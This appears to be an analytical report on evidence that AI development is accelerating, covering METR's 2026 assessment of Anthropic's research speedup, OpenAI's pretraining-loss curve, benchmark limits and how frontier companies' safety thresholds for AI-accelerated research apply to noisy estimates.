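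New tests can distort the trend too. Many benchmarks introduced around 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If such tests made up a growing share of the index, that change could account for some of the 2024 acceleration.

**Checkable tasks** dominate all of these measures. Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Such tasks are also easier to train on, so models may have improved faster there than elsewhere. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests programming too but showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused their training on. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real speedup.

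Automatic marking can also be too generous. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI fixes faults in real software. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. This affects estimates of AI's ability more than estimates of its pace of improvement. If maintainers always rejected half, the number of useful fixes would grow at the same percentage rate as the number that passed. The measured pace would be wrong only if the gap between tests and real work were changing, as Naam argues it is.

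### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties. It doesn't require a set of problems with known solutions, and researchers can use the same measure for weak and strong models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a part of its own codebase that it had held out of training.

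GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki links lower log-perplexity to new abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

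*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated the change of pace for METR by fitting two joined lines to figures published by OpenAI, much as Epoch AI had done with the ECI. OpenAI's figures covered 13 models, and the fit used only the released ones. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a bend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than it would have in the previous five years.

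The slow early rate averages a period of rapid improvement with a long plateau, and the sevenfold figure comes mostly from comparing recent progress with that plateau. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Mowshowitz points out, it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, before improving again from GPT-5.3. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, which means loss in 2026 has been falling only about twice as fast as it did between those two models. If GPT-3.5 is instead dated to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the earlier fall was faster than the recent one.

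A plateau in loss also doesn't prove that research has stalled. If a company's methods become twice as efficient, it can train a better model with the same computing power or an equally good one with half as much. If it does the latter, loss and effective compute (as usually defined) stay the same, even though the research succeeded.

**The 2026 fall** seems to have come mainly from human research and more computing power. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in both and "only in a smaller part to automation", although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The company doesn't quantify automation's share.

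Even a large contribution from AI would leave most of the acceleration unexplained. If automation accounted for 40% of the increase in pace, loss would still have fallen by about 0.10 a year without it, nearly five times the old rate. AI would then be making pretraining progress about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a big effect but far smaller than the overall sevenfold speedup.

Outside evidence fits OpenAI's account. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply all of the accumulated ideas and unused computing power within a few months. On this view, the bend is a delayed gain, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has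 caught up. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate for another year or two, a backlog will be a much less convincing explanation.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph results from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and says OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this.

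The change of tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer pieces, each piece contains more code and is harder to predict. In the new units, GPT-3.5's loss would be about 1.10 instead of 0.99, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o would be about 0.20 instead of 0.09. The sevenfold acceleration would shrink to roughly threefold. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 couldn't have produced the fall in 2026.

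The recent fall would be an artefact only if something had made OpenAI's code easier for newer models to predict without making them better in general. Training on very similar code might do that. A result from Microsoft, which has its own training programme, makes this somewhat less likely. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 with the same test text and tokenizer, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

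### What pretraining loss leaves out

OpenAI itself lists four limits. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as the ability to reason at length. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text.

The unknown minimum makes it hard to say how much faster progress has become. In the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the minimum. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 therefore takes more doublings if the minimum is 0.65 than if it is zero. If we take 0.93 and 0.82 as typical losses before and after the bend, the sevenfold speedup in loss corresponds to an eightfold speedup in the growth of effective compute if the minimum is zero, and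 an almost twelvefold speedup if it is 0.65. Comparing losses directly would then understate the acceleration.

The omission of later training is a bigger problem. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

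| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, with almost the same loss.

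Loss therefore did not show the acceleration of 2024, and the capability indexes seem not to have shown that of 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR's researchers offered in a lightly reviewed note in December. Differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, do not.

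A simpler possibility is that one source of progress partly replaced another. A company might gain 15 points in 2025, with 14 from reinforcement learning and one from pretraining, then gain 15 again in 2026, with eight from reinforcement learning and seven from pretraining. Pretraining's contribution would have risen sevenfold, but the index would have risen no faster. One part of AI development can therefore accelerate without making the finished models improve any faster.

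### Released and internal models

Most public measurements cover only released models, so a change in how long companies wait to release them can look like a change in the pace of research. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 15 points a year and the public gets each model six months after it is ready. If the company eliminates that delay over the course of a year, its released models will improve by 22.5 points that year, and progress will look 1.5 times as fast as it really is. If the delay instead grows from nothing to six months over a year, progress will look half as fast as it really is.

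Leaving out internal models can also hide a real acceleration, because the newest models are the best evidence of the current pace. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the company's estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but METR left that model out when fitting the trend. Dating every model from the end of its training would remove the effect of release delays, but outsiders rarely know those dates.

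## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records, including scores for models the company hadn't released. They published their assessment on 5 November. It is the only outside study so far that covers both the inputs and the outputs of research inside a frontier company. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR asked whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI.

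### Evidence from each stage of research

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data it received, which Mowshowitz lists, covered every step from research inputs to finished models:

| Stage | What METR could examine |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Headcount, training compute in many areas, and spending on running agents |
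| Researcher productivity | Surveys of self-reported uplift by team, code output, and about 15 interviews |
| Research progress | Gains in the efficiency of pretraining, reinforcement learning, data use and hardware use, and which staff had contributed to progress |
| Measured capability | Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what agents spent on them |

Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR worked only from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

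### How much faster the scores rose

For its main measurement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commentary on METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

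The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the noise in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from no speedup, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice of assumption matters because the newest models solve nearly all of the easy tasks, so their scores depend heavily on how far apart the index places the hard ones.

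The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. For example, if Anthropic's real earlier pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, its recent pace would be a speedup of only 1.45. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own series the better guide to its progress.

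The scores may instead have jumped once and then risen only somewhat faster than before. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, and Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that nothing had changed apart from that jump. METR also had scores for three newer models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which the Indian Express reports finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Their scores made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible.

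A jump combined with a smaller change in the trend is still possible given the newer models, as dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well. The unreleased models may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two released models, and their scores differ from those models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes them to be variants of the same pretrained models as the released ones.

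A jump and a steeper trend can produce the same score today but lead to different forecasts. After a six-point jump, a company stays six points above its old trend. If its pace instead rises from 15 to 29 points a year, the gap grows by 14 points every year.

Considering all this and evidence METR couldn't publish, most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. These figures are a judgement that the team didn't fully agree on, although Mowshowitz shortens them to a confidence interval.

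### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had already published several estimates of the speedup from AI. In April 2026 it put the speedup at less than twofold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Infobae explains that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 for a trend that had begun a year earlier. The first figure, "at least 1.5", is a lower bound, so it is compatible with both later figures. The three figures therefore don't show that Anthropic sped up within weeks.

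METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Why METR had expected less

METR's staff initially thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling computing power. For that to happen, they reasoned, some other input would probably have had to grow a great deal. Their summary is reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

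By the growth equation and Greenblatt's assumptions, methods have to improve roughly 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. If they used to become three times as efficient each year, they would now have to become about 16 times as efficient each year.

After a year at that pace, the methods are 5.2 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace, and the remaining improvements are harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, research input has to be 2.5 × 5.2 = 13 times what it would otherwise have been. If β is 0.5, which doubles the returns, it still has to be 5.7 times as large.

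The evidence on individual researchers best supports an uplift of about 1.5 to 3, far below either figure. An overall speedup of 1.3 would be much easier to explain, because by the same calculation (with both exponents at 1) it would require only 2.4 times the research input after a year.

These constants are rough, and the calculation assumes that benchmark points track doublings of effective compute. Still, it suggests that a twofold speedup may reflect more than a steady increase in research labour. For example, a new technique can make improvements easier to find for a while, and benchmark scores can rise faster than general ability.

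METR reached its conclusion despite these doubts, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for it. Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised so many people, since the companies had been describing something like it for months.

### Crediting AI with the speedup

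METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

The published part of METR's argument works mostly by ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. The most obvious alternative to faster research is that training compute began growing faster, and METR is confident that this wasn't the cause. Anthropic's training compute was growing, but steady growth would have kept progress at its old pace, and METR had enough internal data to check whether the growth had sped up.

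METR's assessment doesn't remove the effect of experiment compute. Anthropic's overall spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and more chips for testing ideas would speed up research even if AI did no more of the work. Hiring could also help, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup.

Another researcher directly credited AI, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but the gain is probably less than proportional to the number of extra experiments. Researchers with limited time would have tested their most promising ideas anyway, so the ones they skipped were presumably worth less on average.

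METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. They are presumably also consistent with a 50% increase, because nobody at the company has seen how fast it would progress without AI.

Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. METR concluded that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude collaborated on most of the work under close direction and did none of it autonomously. Progress at Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up well before AI could replace its researchers.

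### What else changed in late 2025

The timing is evidence against the idea that AI caused the whole acceleration. METR's faster trend begins in October 2025, when AI was doing much less of Anthropic's research. Four months later, Claude was still leading less than 1% of the work, and most of the growth in code output came after 2025. The models that Anthropic finished in late 2025 also benefited from research done months earlier, with even weaker tools.

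METR therefore thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. One such factor may be reinforcement learning for reasoning, which seems to have sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 and which Anthropic may have adopted on a large scale only later. METR notes that it could be overestimating the speedup if Anthropic's pace between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, and it lists possible reasons for that. If Anthropic was partly catching up with a known technique, some of its acceleration should fade.

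The causes of the faster progress could also have changed while its rate stayed the same. Suppose a new training technique doubled Anthropic's pace in late 2025, and its effect then faded as researchers used up the easy gains. If help from AI grew as that effect faded, scores could have kept rising at twice the old rate. A straight line would fit those scores well even though one cause had replaced another.

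### What an 80% share means

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 10 to 20 points a year, AI would account for eight of the ten extra points. Without AI's help, the pace would be 12 points a year, so AI would speed up progress by a factor of 20 ÷ 12 = 1.67. The table shows the same calculation for other values, assuming AI contributed little in the earlier period.

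| Speedup over the earlier rate | AI causes half of it | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.13× | 1.23× | 1.3× |
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.67× | 2× |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2.14× | 3× |

AI's own multiplier could therefore be from about 1.1 to 3 and still fit METR's range for the overall speedup. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2024 and 2025, its total effect today is larger than the table shows, because the earlier rate already included part of that effect.

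AI's share of the increase could exceed 100%. If the pace rose from 10 points to 20, but harder problems would have cut it to 9 without AI, then AI would be responsible for 11 points of a 10-point increase. An estimate of 80% implies that everything else at Anthropic, including hiring, new chips and new techniques, more than made up for the growing difficulty of research.

By Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 1.67 would require an uplift of about 3.5, meaning that researchers work as if they were about 3.5 times as fast at everything. That is slightly above the range of 1.5 to 3, but most of the evidence for that range predates the models that Anthropic's staff were using by October. A multiplier of 1.23 would require an uplift of only 1.7. METR's central estimate is therefore plausible, though a smaller effect would fit the other evidence better.

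### The Slack polls

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls in October, which they answered with emoji. Brinsa reports that, on average, they put their uplift from the company's best internal model at about 12. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR had already found an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, and it gave the polls little weight too.

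A single extreme answer can also distort an average. If nine people report a fourfold gain and one reports an 84-fold gain, the average is 12, although the typical answer is four. Anthropic's March survey, which produced an estimate of about four, used the median, so the increase from four to 12 could partly reflect a different way of summarising the answers.

If the true serial labour acceleration were 12, Anthropic's overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast as without AI by Greenblatt's formula, which is near the top of METR's range for the total speedup. The result would match METR's central estimates if the polls overstated the uplift by a factor of about 3.4.

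Under the same formula, the doubling of uplift between polls, from six to 12, would speed up overall progress by about 40% in a few months. METR says its estimate could be too low, in part because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. But an extra 40% over a few months would add only a few points to the index, which would be hard to detect with so few new models.

### Limits in both directions

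AECI consists mainly of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Companies can more easily train models on gradable tasks, so a better training technique could double the rate of progress on the index while improving models' research judgement much less. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

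Some errors could be in the opposite direction, since AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to METR. A model that goes from finishing most of a job to finishing all of it may gain few AECI points but become far more useful, because a person no longer has to finish the work.

METR also looked for obstacles that could stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as limits on data, computing power or improvements in methods, and found no evidence of significant ones. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the main result significant despite these limitations, partly because METR found no clear bottleneck.

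### Evidence the public can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in methods, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

The redactions affect the attribution to AI more than the speedup itself. The AECI trend is public, so people such as dprkay can test other ways of fitting it. Outsiders can't test the 80% figure in the same way, because it depends on the stages between researchers' work and model scores, and much of the evidence about those stages is secret. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence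 had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other companies a roadmap for going faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

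His argument is strongest for specific techniques, which a rival could copy, and weaker for totals, such as the factor by which methods improved in a year. Competitors who saw such a figure would learn little about how to achieve the gain, although they might learn that a large one was possible. A second evaluator could also check the full report under the same confidentiality rules without giving competitors anything. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

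METR disclosed some weaknesses in the process. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check concerned the company's priorities, so losing it does little to weaken the estimate of pace.

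It is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to go public, and investors may like rapid progress. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and a large speedup from AI would bring the company closer to the limits in its safety policy.

### Study designs that could isolate AI's effect

METR could compare Anthropic with its own past, but many things changed at the company between the two periods. A better study would compare researchers with access to different AI systems at the same time.

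Staggered access is one way to do this. When Anthropic finishes a new internal model, it could give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams immediately and to the rest six weeks later. All the teams would have the same new chips, techniques and colleagues during those weeks, so differences in their results would come mainly from the model. Assessors who don't know which model a team used could measure its results by the compute multipliers it finds.

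Each trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but the gains multiply. If five successive models each made teams 1.2 times as productive, AI's contribution would have grown by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5. Explaining a change of pace over time requires this cumulative figure, and the company could measure it without asking anyone to work without AI. Developers' refusal to work without AI undermined METR's earlier trial, but researchers would probably object less to using the previous model for six more weeks.

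The small number of teams would limit what the study could detect. With 20 teams in each group and a standard deviation of half the average result, it could reliably detect only differences of about 45% or more, and would usually miss a gain of 20%. Repeating the trial with each new model would help. Teams also affect each other's results. If those with the new model share their discoveries, the other teams improve too and the measured effect shrinks. If they fill the queue for experiments, they slow the other teams down and the effect looks too large.

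Anthropic could also take a random sample of the improvements that went into a finished model and ask independent reviewers what AI contributed to each and how long it would have taken without AI. Internal records already credit progress to particular members of staff, which would make this easier. The reviewers would still have to guess what would have happened without AI, but they would be judging only work that improved the model, so apps and code that nobody needed wouldn't inflate the result.

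Forecasts would test the explanations against each other. If AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models take over more of the work, unless research becomes harder just as quickly. If a technique adopted in late 2025 was the main cause, the pace should fall back even as automation increases. METR didn't publish forecasts for future models, but Anthropic could give sealed forecasts to an outside evaluator before each training run.

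## Safety thresholds that depend on these measurements

Frontier AI companies publish safety policies that set thresholds, levels of AI ability or progress at which they plan to take extra precautions. Several thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. In its 2023 framework for assessing new models, OpenAI warned that a model improving itself might cause a burst of gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*).

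A company with a safety threshold has to decide whether it has crossed it, even when the estimate is uncertain. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was also about double, but it was very uncertain.

### Inputs, outputs and baselines

A threshold can apply to research inputs, such as whether AI could replace the staff, or to outputs, meaning how fast models improve. Anthropic's entry in the table is from November 2026. The others come from policies that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025, and either company may have changed its wording since.

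| Threshold | Test of what AI can do | Test of how fast progress runs | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Twice the pace expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | Tighter security, and close monitoring of AI development |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | None | Stronger security |
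| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | Substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Tighter security, and a safety review before large internal deployments |
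| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | None | Still tighter security, and the same review |

OpenAI's "High" threshold is closest to a test of researcher productivity, since it compares the model's help with that of a human assistant.

A company can test a new model's abilities before the model has changed the pace of research, so input thresholds can give early warning. But if an input threshold is set at full replacement of the staff, the warning may come too late. Anthropic's pace of research seems to have roughly doubled while people were still directing the work. An output threshold can detect that kind of acceleration, though usually after it has begun.

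The thresholds also require very different speedups. If AI made a company twice as fast as it was in 2024, the company could pass Anthropic's threshold but still be far below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

In October 2024, Anthropic had a single threshold that AI could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic split these into separate thresholds in March 2025. It defined dramatic acceleration as the effective compute of the world's best model growing as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of more than 1,000-fold in one year.

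Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April it clarified that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

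The two readings differ greatly. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and researchers would have to become more than five times as productive to double the speed of overall progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes further conditions in the November version of the pace test. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

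The answer can depend on the baseline. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, as METR guesses for Anthropic, the company would be twice as fast as it used to be but only 1.67 times as fast as it would be today without AI. If Anthropic required a doubling over today's pace without AI, AI would have to account for the entire difference, and a separate condition that it account for a "substantial part" would be unnecessary. The historical comparison therefore seems more important in practice.

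### A survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It concluded that the model couldn't, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic's risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

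METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this evidence. One was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which few people would call very low for a dangerous capability. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

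Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so any employee who had mistakenly chosen "unlikely" got no chance to reconsider. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no.

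The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. They first read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems, but the coarse answer options a significant one.

METR objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because AI research was not fully automated. Progress could still become massively faster if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. This objection would apply even if the survey were perfect, since the question about replacing a junior employee could miss such a speedup.

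METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A company doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it decides whether to release a model, so the February review gives little reassurance about similar decisions in future. METR suggested tracking leading indicators instead, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on research inputs.

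### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic paid much more attention to pace in its next risk report, in August 2026. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version it gave to METR, where, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

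METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is correct, but the public could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which they describe as an early warning. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it by that date.

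Part of the difficulty was deciding how much of the speedup to credit to AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend was continuing. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' later assessment alongside the policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

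### The November determination

McCandlish is a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat that the analysis he promised on 5 November would also cover how the company stood relative to its policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

Anthropic disclosed its conclusion five days later, in the paperwork for its stock market listing. Zinner compares three versions of the filing:

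| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the safety report was assessing a single model, while the determination was about where the company's research is heading.

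The policy reasonably allows a decision based on expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

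By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks early, which may explain why the news appeared in a filing first.

### Applying a threshold to a noisy estimate

An estimate just below a threshold provides almost the same evidence as one just above it. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's benchmark trend implies a standard error of about 16%. With an error of that size and no other evidence, an estimate of 1.97 means about a 46% chance that the true speedup is above two, and an estimate of 2.03 means about a 54% chance. A company that acts on only one of these estimates is responding mostly to measurement error.

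What a company does when it is unsure therefore matters a great deal. The table shows when the company would act under three rules, each with the same 16% error.

| Rule | Estimated speedup at which the company acts |
|---|---|
| Act unless 95% sure that the pace hasn't doubled | 1.54× |
| Act when the best estimate reaches double | 2× |
| Act only when 95% sure that the pace has doubled | 2.6× |

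If the speedup doubled every year, the most and least cautious rules would be about nine months apart. The real uncertainty is larger, because the estimate also depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks.

Waiting for a full year of evidence adds a delay. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Suppose a company's pace of progress starts at the baseline and doubles smoothly each year. After 12 months, its pace is twice the baseline. But it takes almost six more months before the company has made two years' worth of baseline progress in the previous 12 months, and by then its pace is about 2.8 times the baseline.

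The company also chooses which indicators to trust, and it bears the burden if they show that it has crossed the threshold. Even honest staff can prefer the more convenient of two defensible methods. Choosing the indicator, the baseline and the rule for uncertain cases in advance would reduce this problem. A company could also increase its precautions in stages, starting some at an estimated speedup of 1.5, so that the difference between an estimate of 1.97 and one of 2.03 would matter less.

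### What changes at the threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to slow down, though the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

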